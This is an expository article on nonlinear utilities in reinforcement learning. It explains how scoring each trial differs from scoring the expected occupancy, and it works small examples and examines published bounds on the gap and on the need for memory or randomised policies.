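# Nonlinear utility in reinforcement learning: scoring each run or scoring the average over runs

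## Two places to apply a nonlinear utility

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller learns how to behave by acting in an environment and observing the results. In the standard version, the designer assigns a number, called the reward, to each situation, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns the most reward on average. Some goals, such as covering every part of a building or closely matching a human demonstrator's movements, do not fit this version because they depend on the whole run of behaviour. For these goals, the designer writes a nonlinear function, called a utility function, that scores the whole run.

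Because of chance, the same agent in the same environment will behave differently from one run to the next. The designer must also choose whether to score each run and average the scores, or average the runs and score the average. With a nonlinear function, the two methods can give the same agent different scores and can rank two agents differently.

### Trials, visits and occupancy

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the first state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agent's action. One complete interaction is a trial (many authors write "run" or "episode"). For now, we assume every trial lasts T steps.

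A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A memoryless, or Markov, policy uses only the current state and possibly the time step. A stationary policy is a memoryless policy with the same rule at every time step. A memory-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the trial. The word "Markov" in the model's name describes the environment, whose next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not restrict the policy.

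Now run a policy π for one trial and count visits. The share of the trial spent in state s is

d_1(s) = (1/T) × (number of steps at which the agent is in s),

and these shares, taken over all the states, make up the trial's empirical state distribution, d_1. It is a random quantity, since another trial of the same policy may give other shares. Pooling the visits of n trials gives d_n, which is random too. The expected occupancy, d^π, is the average of the empirical distribution over all the trials that the policy could produce.

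The formula for that average is short. At any one step the count for s goes up by 1 if the agent is there and by 0 if it is not, so the average contribution of step t is simply the probability of being in s at that step. Adding over the steps and dividing by T gives

d^π(s) = E[d_1(s)] = (1/T) × Σ_t P(s_t = s).

Pooling does not change this mean, so E[d_n] = d^π for every n. The scatter of d_n around the mean shrinks as n grows, at least when the trials are independent. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on these definitions. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses the counterpart for interactions that never end, where a visit at step t has weight (1−γ)γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. There too, the expected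 occupancy is the mean of the empirical one. Many papers count state-action pairs instead of states, which does not change the argument.

The average over runs may not resemble any single run. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each run, then spends the whole run in either the left room or the right room. Its expected occupancy is 50% for each room, but it never divides its time between them within a run.

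### Why ordinary reward hides the difference

Let r(s) be the reward for a visit to state s. The average reward per step in one trial is then Σ_s r(s) d_1(s), or r·d_1 for short, and multiplying by T recovers the total. Averaging over trials gives

E[r·d_1] = r·E[d_1] = r·d^π.

The first step works because the reward vector r is constant and expectation is linear. For every policy, scoring each trial and then averaging (the left side) gives the same number as averaging the trials and then scoring (the right side), so both sides have the same best policies. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the equality also holds for d_n with any n. A theorist who works with r·d^π and an engineer who averages the returns of a batch of twenty trials are therefore solving the same problem.

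If we replace r·d with a nonlinear utility F(d), the middle step fails because averaging the values of a nonlinear function generally gives a different result from applying the function to the average. For example, the squares of 0 and 2 average to 2, but the square of their average is 1.

Three kinds of goal call for such a function. One is even coverage of the states, often called pure exploration. The usual score is the entropy of the state distribution, H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log d(s), which is zero when the agent stays in one state and largest when it spends equal time in all of them. A fixed reward cannot always replace this score. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. For any fixed reward over states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, but in some environments every policy that maximises the entropy of the expected occupancy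 has to randomise. Intuitively, a fixed reward gives the same amount for the hundredth visit to a corridor as for the first, while a designer who wants coverage values the hundredth visit less.

Another example is imitation, where the designer wants the agent's state distribution to be close to a demonstrator's, d_E, as measured by squared distance or by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). Spending more time in a state is good up to the demonstrator's share of time there and bad beyond it.

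Avoiding risk is the third, and it fits less well with the other two. A risk-averse designer cares about the spread of outcomes across trials, for example the average return in the worst tenth of them. But r·d^π is a single average for each policy, so it doesn't show that spread. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines risk with coverage. A robot has three rooms to explore as evenly as it can. Travel between rooms 0 and 1 is safe, but an attempt to cross from room 1 to room 2 may, with some probability ε, damage the robot beyond repair. A policy that attempts the crossing gets a better coverage score when the robot survives and a worse one when it is damaged. A policy that shuttles between rooms 0 and 1 gets the same intermediate score every time. The paper compares the two with the entropic risk measure, which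 has an adjustable parameter β. Near β = 0 the measure reduces to the plain average of the per-trial scores, and the crossing policy ranks higher. At high β the bad trials weigh more, and the shuttling policy ranks higher. This comparison needs the whole distribution of per-trial scores, so each trial has to be scored separately.

### How the expected occupancy became the standard input

Despite such cases, the literature on nonlinear goals developed around the expected occupancy. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn in an environment without reward. They proposed a policy whose induced state distribution maximises a concave function, with entropy as the main example. They defined this distribution as the discounted expected occupancy.

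That choice has a large mathematical advantage, because maximising a concave function of the occupancy, such as its entropy, is a standard convex optimisation problem. Linear equations describe the set of achievable occupancies. Each equation requires, in effect, that the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The entropy of the occupancy is not, however, a concave function of the policy. Hazan and colleagues construct a six-state environment in which blending two policies' action probabilities gives a lower entropy than the average of the two policies' entropies. Gradually improving a policy is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to reach the best one.

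The algorithm uses this to turn the nonlinear problem into a sequence of ordinary ones. In each round, it estimates the occupancy of the current policy and takes the gradient of the utility at that occupancy as a temporary reward. For entropy, this gives more reward where the policy visits less often. It then finds a good policy for the temporary reward by ordinary methods and adds that policy to a mixture with a small weight. To run the final mixture, an agent draws one component policy at the start of a trial and follows it to the end. The mixture's expected occupancy is the weighted average of the components' occupancies, and the proof requires only this. A single trial, though, shows only one component's behaviour, as with the agent that tosses a coin to choose between two rooms.

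Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, extended the approach to general concave functions of the state-action occupancy, with ordinary reward as the linear case. They noted that the Bellman equation no longer holds, because the score no longer splits into a sum over steps. That equation writes the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and methods that depend on it, such as Q-learning, no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues instead searched over policies directly. They proved that, without function approximation, their method reaches the global optimum, again because the problem is convex when written in terms of occupancy.

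Zahavy and colleagues then recast the problem as a game between one player that sets rewards and another that picks policies. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be the second player. Their framework includes earlier methods for exploration, imitation and constrained problems as special cases. The field now has several names, including convex reinforcement learning, concave-utility reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning with general utilities. The choice between "convex" and "concave" mostly depends on whether a paper minimises a cost or maximises a utility.

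Replacing r·d^π with F(d^π) changes only the function applied to the occupancy. But the occupancy is already an average over trials, and averaging before applying the function, which makes no difference when the function is linear, can change the result when it is nonlinear. In their 2022 paper, Mutti and colleagues described using the average occupancy this way as an implicit assumption of infinitely many trials. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its utility on the expected occupancy.

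### Three objectives and a three-visit example

With a utility F in hand, the designer can ask the agent to maximise any of the following:

- the single-trial objective, E[F(d_1)], which scores the distribution of each trial and averages the scores;
- the n-trial objective, E[F(d_n)], which pools the visits of n trials, scores the pooled distribution, and averages over the batches of n trials that could have occurred;
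- the expected-occupancy objective, F(d^π), which averages over all possible trials first and scores once. Its other name is the infinite-trials objective, because under mild conditions the n-trial objective approaches it as n grows.

The number in each objective's name is the number of trials combined before F is applied. The single-trial objective is still an expectation over everything that might happen, and estimating it well may take thousands of simulated trials. Averaging the separate scores of fifty trials therefore estimates the single-trial objective, not the 50-trial one. The same choice arises when F is a function of total rewards on several objectives instead of a function of state visits. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has its own names for applying F before and after averaging.

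The objectives can differ even in a very small environment. Consider one with three states, left (L), middle (M) and right (R), where each trial consists of three visits. The agent starts in L or R with equal chance, then moves to M. There it makes its only choice, L or R, and the trial ends with that third visit. The utility is the entropy of the three visits, in bits.

A single trial has only two possible scores. If the agent ends on the opposite side from where it started, it has visited each state once, and the entropy is log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits. If it returns to its starting side, the three states' shares of the visits are two thirds, one third and zero, and the entropy is 0.918 bits.

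The first policy flips a fair coin at M, and the four possible trials, LML, LMR, RML and RMR, are equally likely. The shares of time spent in L are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which average to 1/3. R has the same average by symmetry, and M's share is always 1/3. The expected occupancy is therefore even and scores 1.585 bits, the maximum for three states. But half of the trials miss one side and score 0.918 bits, so the average score per trial is (1.585 + 0.918)/2 = 1.252 bits.

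A second policy remembers where it started and goes to the other side. It visits all three states in every trial, so each trial scores 1.585 bits, as does the expected occupancy. A third policy, for contrast, always goes left.

| Policy at M | Expected occupancy (L, M, R) | Utility of the expected occupancy | Average utility of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 bits | 1.252 bits |
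| Go to the side not yet visited | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Always go left | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1.459 bits | 1.252 bits |

The coin flip and the other-side policy have identical expected occupancies, so the expected-occupancy objective gives them identical scores whatever the utility function F. The two policies differ in how visits combine within a trial, but averaging discards that information before F is applied. The last row shows the opposite disagreement. Always going left covers the states as well per trial as the coin flip does, since both miss a side in half of the trials. But always going left misses the same side each time, and only the expected-occupancy objective gives it a lower score for that.

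A linear reward would show none of these differences in the first two rows. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each visit to L, the coin-flip policy gets 2, 1, 1 or 0 with equal chance, while the other-side policy always gets 1. Both average 1, and calculating the reward from the expected occupancy also gives 3 × 1/3 = 1 for both.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, introduced the problem with a larger version of this example. Their agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to tour both and return. Under the expected-occupancy objective, an optimal memoryless policy picks a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. In a single trial, the agent may therefore tour the left room twice, the right room twice, or each room once. The paper treats these three outcomes as equally likely, but two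 independent fair choices give them probabilities of one quarter, one quarter and one half. The agent therefore misses a room in half of the trials, the same proportion as in the three-visit example. They remark that a person in the agent's place would visit one room and then the other.

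## How the score depends on the number of trials

In the three-visit example, the coin-flip policy averages 1.252 bits when each trial is scored separately and scores 1.585 bits on its expected occupancy. With a concave utility such as entropy, the expected occupancy always scores at least as high as the trials' average score. The gap depends on how many trials the designer pools, how much they differ, and the shape of the utility.

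### Which score is higher

A concave function lies on or below each of its tangent planes. Take the plane that touches F at the expected occupancy d^π, and let g be its slope. Then, for every batch of n trials,

F(d_n) ≤ F(d^π) + g·(d_n − d^π).

Now average both sides over all the batches that could have occurred. Since E[d_n] = d^π, the last term averages to zero, which leaves

E[F(d_n)] ≤ F(d^π).

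This is Jensen's inequality, which Mutti and colleagues (2023) use to show that the n-trial and expected-occupancy objectives differ in general. A convex function lies on or above its tangent planes, so the inequality reverses. But designers usually minimise convex functions, such as the distance from a demonstrator. The expected-occupancy objective therefore overestimates performance both when F is concave and maximised and when it is convex and minimised. If F is neither convex nor concave, the error can go in either direction.

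The gap vanishes when F is linear, because F then coincides with its tangent plane. It also vanishes when every trial has the same shares of time in each state, since d_n then always equals d^π. For example, the other-side policy produces two different trials, LMR and RML, but both visit each state once, so the policy scores 1.585 bits under every objective. For a strictly concave F, any variation in the shares produces a positive gap. Mutti and colleagues state the strict inequality for every strictly concave F and every finite n, which is slightly too strong, because the gap is zero for policies like this one.

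### Which goals are affected

Mutti and colleagues classify the common goals of convex reinforcement learning by whether the finite-trials and infinite-trials versions are equivalent. They prove some of these classifications in their appendix.

| Goal | What the designer scores | Equivalent? | Proof in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | r·d | Yes | Yes |
| Reward under a linear constraint | r·d, with λ·d at most c | Yes | Yes |
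| Imitation | Distance or KL divergence from the demonstrator's d_E | No | For squared Euclidean distance and KL divergence |
| Pure exploration | Entropy of d | No | Yes |
| Risk aversion | Average of r·d over its worst outcomes, or r·d minus its variance | No | No |
| Diverse skills | KL divergence of each skill's distribution from the average over skills | No | No |

The entry for linear constraints assumes that the limit c applies to the average over trials, not to every run. Risk aversion does not fit the table neatly because it concerns the spread of r·d across trials rather than a single state distribution, but its "no" entry is essentially correct.

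For the other "no" entries that the appendix covers, Mutti and colleagues claim that the best value differs between the two versions for every n. The three-visit example is a counterexample, because the other-side policy is optimal under both versions, with a value of 1.585 bits in each. A safer reading of "not equivalent" is that the best values can differ, depending on the environment.

### How fast the gap closes

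Fix a policy, run n independent trials, and suppose that F is smooth near d^π. Let Q be the matrix of second derivatives of F at d^π. A second-order expansion gives

F(d_n) ≈ F(d^π) + g·(d_n − d^π) + ½ (d_n − d^π)ᵀ Q (d_n − d^π).

The middle term averages to zero, as before. The average of the last term depends only on the variances and covariances of the shares, and pooling n independent trials divides all of these by n. If C is the covariance matrix of the shares in one trial, then

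F(d^π) − E[F(d_n)] ≈ −tr(QC) / (2n),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. So the gap shrinks as 1/n, and its size depends on the curvature of F (through Q) and on the variation between trials (through C).

For entropy, the second derivatives are −1/d^π(s), and the formula becomes

gap ≈ (1/2n) × Σ_s Var[d_1(s)] / d^π(s).

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Dividing by d^π(s) makes a given amount of variation matter more in states the agent rarely visits.

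The coin-flip policy is a convenient check because its predicted gap and exact score are both easy to compute. Its share of time in L is 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0 with equal chance, which has variance 1/18. R's share has the same variance, and M's share never varies. Dividing each variance by 1/3 and adding gives 1/3, and half of that is 1/6 of a nat, or 0.24 bits, so the predicted gap is 0.24/n bits. For the exact score, each trial has two fair and independent choices of side (the start and the end), so the number of visits to L in n trials has the same distribution as the number of heads in 2n coin tosses.

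| Trials pooled (n) | Exact score, bits | Exact gap | Predicted gap, 0.24/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.252 | 0.333 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 1.439 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 1.534 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 1.560 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| No limit | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is more than a quarter too low for a single trial and within 3% by ten trials.

The gap differs between policies, so the number of trials can change how they rank. Consider an agent that always ends on the right after starting on the left, and that, after starting on the right, crosses to the left only one time in ten. It visits all three states in 55% of trials, against 50% for the coin flip, so it scores higher on the single-trial objective, by 1.285 bits to 1.252. But it consistently favours the right side, which counts against it when trials are pooled. With two trials it scores lower than the coin flip, by 1.388 bits to 1.439,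 and on the expected occupancy it scores lower by 1.484 to 1.585.

The 1/n rate depends on F being smooth. Suppose the designer scores coverage by the sum of the absolute differences between the actual shares and one third. This function has a kink at perfectly even coverage, which is the coin-flip policy's expected occupancy. The average distance from the kink shrinks as 1/√n, like a standard deviation. For the coin flip, it falls from 0.333 with one trial to 0.038 with a hundred, a factor of about nine, while the entropy gap falls from 0.333 to 0.0024 bits.

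### What it costs to optimise the wrong objective

Suppose a designer finds the best policy for the expected occupancy, π*, and deploys it for n trials. The best policy for n trials, π†, may be a different one. The loss is the difference between their n-trial scores. Mutti and colleagues gave an upper bound on it in their 2022 paper, and the 2023 version reads

loss ≤ 4LT × √(2S log(4T/δ) / n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

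S is the number of states, T the number of steps in a trial, n the number of trials and δ a small probability of failure that the designer chooses. L measures how steep the utility is. The theorem assumes that F is Lipschitz, meaning that for any two state distributions x and y,

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖₁,

where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all the states.

The proof first compares each policy with itself. Write U_n(π) for the n-trial score of a policy and U_∞(π) for its expected-occupancy score. Since π* has the highest U_∞ of all policies,

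U_n(π†) − U_n(π*) ≤ |U_n(π†) − U_∞(π†)| + |U_∞(π*) − U_n(π*)|.

The loss is at most the sum of two gaps, one for each policy. By the Lipschitz condition, each gap is at most L times the average distance between d_n and d^π. This distance is no larger than the greatest distance, at any single time step, between the shares of the n trials in each state and the corresponding probabilities. By a standard concentration inequality, the distance at one step is at most √(2S log(2/δ′)/n), except with probability δ′. There are T steps and two policies, so setting δ′ = δ/(2T) makes all 2T bounds hold at once, except with probability δ, and turns the logarithm into log(4T/δ).

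These steps give 2L × √(2S log(4T/δ)/n), which is smaller than the published bound by a factor of 2T. The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" is also out of place, because the loss is a fixed number, the difference between two averages. The proof introduces the probability when it replaces an average distance with a limit that holds only most of the time.

The published bound is very loose for small problems. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in the ‖·‖₁ distance, so no loss can exceed 2L. With three states, six steps and δ = 0.05, the bound for a single trial is about 146L. It drops below 2L only at about 5,300 trials. Without the extra factor of 2T, it would do so at 38 trials.

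For independent trials, a more direct argument gives a bound that does not depend on T or δ. The variances of the shares in one trial add up to less than 1, so the average distance between d_n and d^π is at most √(S/n), and the loss is at most 2L√(S/n). With three states, this bound is below 2L from the fourth trial on. The bound also shows that long trials are not in themselves a problem, despite the factor T in the published bound.

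A concave utility allows a further simplification. By Jensen's inequality, U_n(π†) is no higher than U_∞(π†), which is no higher than U_∞(π*). Therefore

loss ≤ U_∞(π*) − U_n(π*).

The right side involves only π*, the policy the designer already has. To estimate it, the designer can simulate π*, score batches of n trials, and subtract their average score from the expected-occupancy score. If the difference is small, solving the harder n-trial problem would gain little. If F is also smooth, the 1/n expansion applies to this difference, so the loss falls faster than the theorem's 1/√n rate. In the three-visit example, the coin flip is optimal for the expected occupancy, and its single-trial gap of 0.333 bits equals its loss to the other-side policy.

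Entropy, used for exploration, and KL divergence, used for imitation, are not Lipschitz where some state has a share of zero. The slope of entropy's −x log x term grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no finite L works. KL divergence has the same problem, and it is infinite if the agent visits a state that the demonstrator never visits. Shares of zero are common in short trials, and half of the coin-flip policy's trials visit only one side.

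The usual fix is to smooth the distribution by mixing in a small uniform share ε before scoring it. For KL divergence, the designer smooths the demonstrator's distribution too. For entropy with three states and ε = 0.01, this gives L ≈ 2.8 nats. But the smoothed entropy ranges over only about 1.05 nats, so with six steps and δ = 0.05 the published bound is uninformative below roughly 150,000 trials.

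Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound does not show that the loss is large in any particular environment, and they offer three small simulations as evidence that the loss is real. One is exploration in three states over six steps. Another is a risk-averse investment problem over five steps, scored by the average of the worst 40% of outcomes. The last is imitation in two states over twelve steps, where the demonstrator spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. They ran each policy 1,000 times and compared single-trial scores. In the exploration problem, the policy optimised for single trials covered the states evenly every time, while the policy optimised for the expected occupancy randomised in all three states and sometimes covered them unevenly. In the imitation problem, the single-trial policy matched the demonstrator's shares exactly, while the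 other sometimes missed them.

These simulations are better evidence of a loss than the theorem, which is uninformative at n = 1. But the policies they compare differ in more than their objective, since the single-trial policies could use memory, unlike the expected-occupancy policies.

### One endless run with discounting

A single run that never ends contains unlimited visits, so it might seem able to replace unlimited trials. In a remark on earlier work, Mutti and colleagues wrote that the difference between finite and infinite trials "fades away" in infinite-horizon problems. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) contains a similar remark.

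*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025; first posted in 2024) showed that this is not true in general. The paper credits a 1970 book by Derman with first noticing that the two objectives differ for long-run averages, though Derman gave no concrete examples. The paper's results depend on how the designer counts visits in an endless run.

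With the discounted weights (1−γ)γ^t, early steps have most of the weight however long the run lasts. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps have 90% of it, so later steps can do little to average out an unusual start.

Santos and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that a gap can exist. The agent begins in a start state, moves to one of two rooms, and stays there. The designer wants even coverage and minimises the cost f(d) = Σ_s d(s)². In any one run, the start state has weight 1−γ and the chosen room has weight γ, so the cost is (1−γ)² + γ². If the agent picks each room half of the time, the expected occupancy gives each room weight γ/2, and the cost of that occupancy is (1−γ)² + γ²/2. The gap is γ²/2 for one run and γ²/(2n) for n runs.

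By comparison, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to pick a room has a gap of γ²(1−γ)/(2(1+γ)) for a single run.

| Discount factor γ | Gap if the agent stays in its first room | Gap if the agent picks again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.0025 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both agents have a gap at any γ below 1. Moving γ closer to 1 gives later steps more weight, which helps only the agent whose later steps differ from its first step.

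The general result is a lower bound for strongly convex costs, which are costs whose curvature is at least some positive number c in every direction. For n independent runs,

f_n − f_∞ ≥ (c/2n) × Σ_{s,a} Var[d_1(s,a)],

where f_n is the n-trial cost, f_∞ is the cost of the expected occupancy, and d_1(s,a) is the discounted share of action a in state s during one run. The formula resembles the second-order expansion, but it uses the minimum curvature instead of the curvature at d^π, which makes it a guarantee and not an approximation. For negative entropy and KL divergence, c is 1, because the second derivatives are 1/d(s,a) and no share exceeds 1. For the sum of squares, c is 2, and the bound equals the true gap in the example with two rooms. The same argument works for trials of fixed length. For the coin-flip policy it guarantees a gap of 0.08/n bits, a third of the 0.24/n from the expansion.

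The designer can compute this bound without simulation. Each d_1(s,a) is (1−γ) times the discounted return when the reward is 1 for taking action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and formulas for the variance of a discounted return have existed since the 1980s.

Santos and colleagues also prove an upper bound, for a Lipschitz cost and runs cut off after H steps. With A as the number of actions, the score of a batch of n runs differs from the expected-occupancy score by at most

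L × (√(2SA log(2H/δ)/n) + 2γ^H),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability makes sense here, because the score of one particular batch is random. The first term covers the variation between runs and the second covers the missing steps after the cut-off. With three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound becomes informative at 25 runs, and at 1,000 runs it allows a difference of about 0.32L.

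For a fixed number of runs, this upper bound grows without limit as H increases, although the true difference can never exceed 2L. The growth comes from the proof, which controls the worst of the H steps. The evidence that the gap persists in an endless run is therefore the example and the lower bound, not the upper bound.

Cutting off a run matters much less than having few runs. In their paper on online planning, Santos and colleagues show that a policy optimal for the single-trial objective over H steps loses at most 8Lγ^H on the infinite-horizon version. At γ = 0.9, 64 steps bring this below 0.01L.

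### One endless run with long-run averages

The designer can instead weight all the steps equally and take the limit of the shares as the run gets longer. The early steps then affect the score only if they determine where the agent ends up.

Under a stationary policy, the agent moves between states as a Markov chain. The chain has one or more recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the agent never leaves once inside and in which it keeps returning to every state. An environment is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some states outside it that the agent eventually leaves for good. All other environments are multichain.

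Santos and colleagues prove that in a unichain environment the gap is zero for every stationary policy and any number of runs, if the cost is continuous and bounded. (KL divergence meets this condition if the demonstrator's shares stay above some positive minimum.) Every run ends up in the single region, and by the ergodic theorem the shares of time there settle to the same values with probability one. The runs may differ at every step, but their long-run shares are identical, so the condition of no variation holds.

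In a multichain environment, chance may decide which region the agent ends up in. The example with two rooms is of this kind. With equal chances, every single run costs 1 and the expected occupancy costs 0.5, however long the run lasts. For a strongly convex cost, Santos and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

(c/2n) × Σ_l α_l(1−α_l) × Σ_{s in region l} Σ_a π(a|s)² μ_l(s)².

Here α_l is the probability of ending in region l, and μ_l(s) is the share of time the agent then spends in state s. The factor α_l(1−α_l) is zero when the agent is certain to end in the region or certain not to, and largest when α_l is one half.

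This bound can be far below the true gap when the regions are large. Suppose an agent is equally likely to end up in either of two regions of 100 states each, and visits every state in its region equally often. If the score is the entropy of the states visited, the bound guarantees a gap of at least 0.0025 nats. The actual gap is 0.69 nats, because a single run covers 100 states evenly while the expected occupancy covers 200.

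Not every policy in a multichain environment has a gap, as experiments by Santos and colleagues show. They fixed a policy in each of three small environments (one for exploration, one for imitation, and the two-room example) and estimated the scores with 100 random seeds. At γ below 1, scores from a small number of runs could differ considerably from the expected-occupancy score, even when the runs were endless. As γ approached 1, the gap disappeared in the exploration and imitation environments, where the chosen policies had only one region. It remained in the two-room environment, where it is γ²/2 for a single run if the cost is the plain sum of squares, as calculated above.

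They then added a little noise to every transition, so that the agent could jump from any state to any other. This made all three environments unichain. The gap disappeared in all three, including the two-room environment, as γ approached 1, but remained at lower γ.

A little noise may not solve the problem in practice, because the theorem describes the limit and a real run may end long before the shares settle. Suppose an agent starts in either of two rooms with equal chance and switches rooms with probability 0.001 at each step. By the sum-of-squares cost, the gap for one run is 0.28 after 1,000 steps, more than half of the 0.5 for an agent that can never switch. The gap falls to 0.005 only after about 100,000 steps.

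The unichain result also applies only to stationary policies, so it does not cover the mixtures that the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues produces. With a mixture, the agent draws one component policy for each run, and the long-run shares are those of that component. If the components' occupancies differ, the shares vary from run to run, and a strictly concave utility has a gap even in a unichain environment. The designer can remove the gap by converting the mixture into a single stationary policy that chooses each action in each state in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there on average. In a unichain environment, this policy has the same expected occupancy as the mixture, and every endless run reproduces that occupancy.

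## When the best policy needs memory or randomness

After a mixture is converted into a single stationary policy, the agent no longer has to remember which component it drew. A similar conversion turns any policy, however much memory it uses, into a stationary one with the same expected occupancy. Memory therefore cannot raise an expected-occupancy score, although it can raise a single-trial score. Randomness can raise an expected-occupancy score but not a single-trial score.

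### Why memory cannot change the expected occupancy

Take any policy π. Let P_t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and P_t(s,a) the probability that it is there and takes action a. Now define a memoryless policy π′ that, in state s at step t, takes action a with probability

π′_t(a|s) = P_t(s,a) / P_t(s).

This copy takes each action as often as π does on average over all the histories that lead to state s at step t.

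The copy has the same state probabilities as π at every step. These agree at the first step because the environment chooses the start. Suppose they agree at step t. Then the copy is in s and takes a with probability P_t(s) × P_t(s,a)/P_t(s) = P_t(s,a), which is also the probability under π. The next state depends only on s and a, so the state probabilities agree at step t+1, and likewise at every later step. Mutti and colleagues took this argument from Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for their 2022 paper on exploration. Because the policies match at every step, they also match over fixed-length trials, discounted visits and long-run averages. The match doesn't depend on F, so the two policies have equal expected-occupancy scores for any utility.

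In the three-visit example, the other-side policy goes right from M in half of the trials and left in the other half. Its memoryless copy goes each way with probability one half, so it is the coin-flip policy. The copy has the same even occupancy but scores 0.333 bits lower on the single-trial objective.

With trials of fixed length, the copy may need to depend on the time step. Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can wait or move to B, and B always leads to C. In a trial of three visits, waiting once and then moving gives A, A, B, so the occupancy is two thirds for A, one third for B and zero for C. A stationary policy can't reproduce this occupancy, because if it ever moves from A, it sometimes moves at the first opportunity and ends in C.

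With discounting, the policy doesn't even need to depend on the time step. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use the same kind of ratio, but sum each policy's expected discounted visits over all steps. If μ(s,a) is that sum for action a in state s, and μ(s) is the sum for the state, the stationary policy that takes a in state s with probability μ(s,a)/μ(s) has the same discounted occupancy as the original policy.

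Their illustration has a single state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". The original policy continues a fixed number of times and then stops, so all of its trials have the same length. Its stationary copy stops with the same probability at every step, which is about 0.059 for nine continuations and γ = 0.9. The two policies then have identical discounted counts of both actions, but only about 3% of the copy's trials last exactly ten steps, the length of every trial under the original. Laroche and colleagues also prove that every trial the original can produce has a positive probability under the copy. The copy also produces trials that the original never would.

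Laroche and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved the discounted result before. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof for countable state spaces to Borkar in 1988, and more general versions to Piunovskiy in 1997 and to Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012. The newer part of Laroche and colleagues' work concerns problems without discounting. In these problems, the expected number of visits to a state may be infinite, so the ratio may be undefined and a stationary copy may not exist. A stationary copy does exist if every deterministic stationary policy has a finite expected number of visits.

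### Why the best occupancy may need a random policy

The achievable occupancies of state-action pairs form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected ordinary reward is linear in these occupancies, so it always has a maximum at a corner and never requires a random policy. A strictly concave function such as entropy can have its only maximum in the interior, and a memoryless policy then has to randomise to reach it.

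A two-visit example shows this. The agent always starts in M and makes one move, to L or to R. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected occupancy is one quarter in L, one half in M and one quarter in R, giving an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it always goes the same way, its occupancy is one half in M and one half on that side, giving an entropy of 1 bit.

Memory doesn't help here because the start is fixed and the moves are deterministic. Any deterministic policy produces the same trial every time, so only a random choice can spread the visits over both sides. But in the three-visit example the start is random, and the other-side policy uses that variation to reach a perfectly even occupancy without making random choices, while the deterministic memoryless policies reach only 1.459 bits.

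Under the single-trial objective, flipping the coin doesn't improve the score in the two-visit example. Each trial visits M and one side, so every policy scores 1 bit.

### A deterministic policy is enough for one trial

Mutti and colleagues proved in 2023 that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for the single-trial objective. Their proof turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each history as a state of its own:

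1. Make a new state for every history that can occur, from a bare starting state up to a complete trial.
2. Keep the actions. When the agent acts, the new state is the old history with the latest step attached, and the original environment determines the probabilities.
3. Give a reward of F(d_1) for reaching a complete history, where d_1 is that history's empirical distribution, and a reward of zero everywhere else.

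The expected total reward in the new environment is E[F(d_1)], the single-trial objective. Since the new environment has an ordinary reward, a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for it. Each state in the new environment is the whole history so far, so in the original environment the same policy is deterministic and memory-dependent.

In the three-visit example, an agent with the history L, M can reach LMR, worth 1.585 bits, or LML, worth 0.918 bits, so it should go right. After R, M, it should go left. A random choice at either point would have an expected value between the two, so it can't beat the better choice.

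The argument doesn't require concavity. It works for any bounded function of a completed trial, including functions that depend on the order of events. It doesn't carry over to the expected-occupancy objective, because F(d^π) is not an average of scores for individual histories. The number of histories grows exponentially with trial length, so the construction is mainly useful as a proof. Santos and colleagues reach the same conclusion about deterministic policies for discounted runs that stop after a fixed number of steps.

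### What a memoryless policy loses

In the new environment, a memoryless agent sees only the last entry of the true state. Mutti and colleagues describe the consequences with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a quantity into the average variance within groups and the variance of the group averages.

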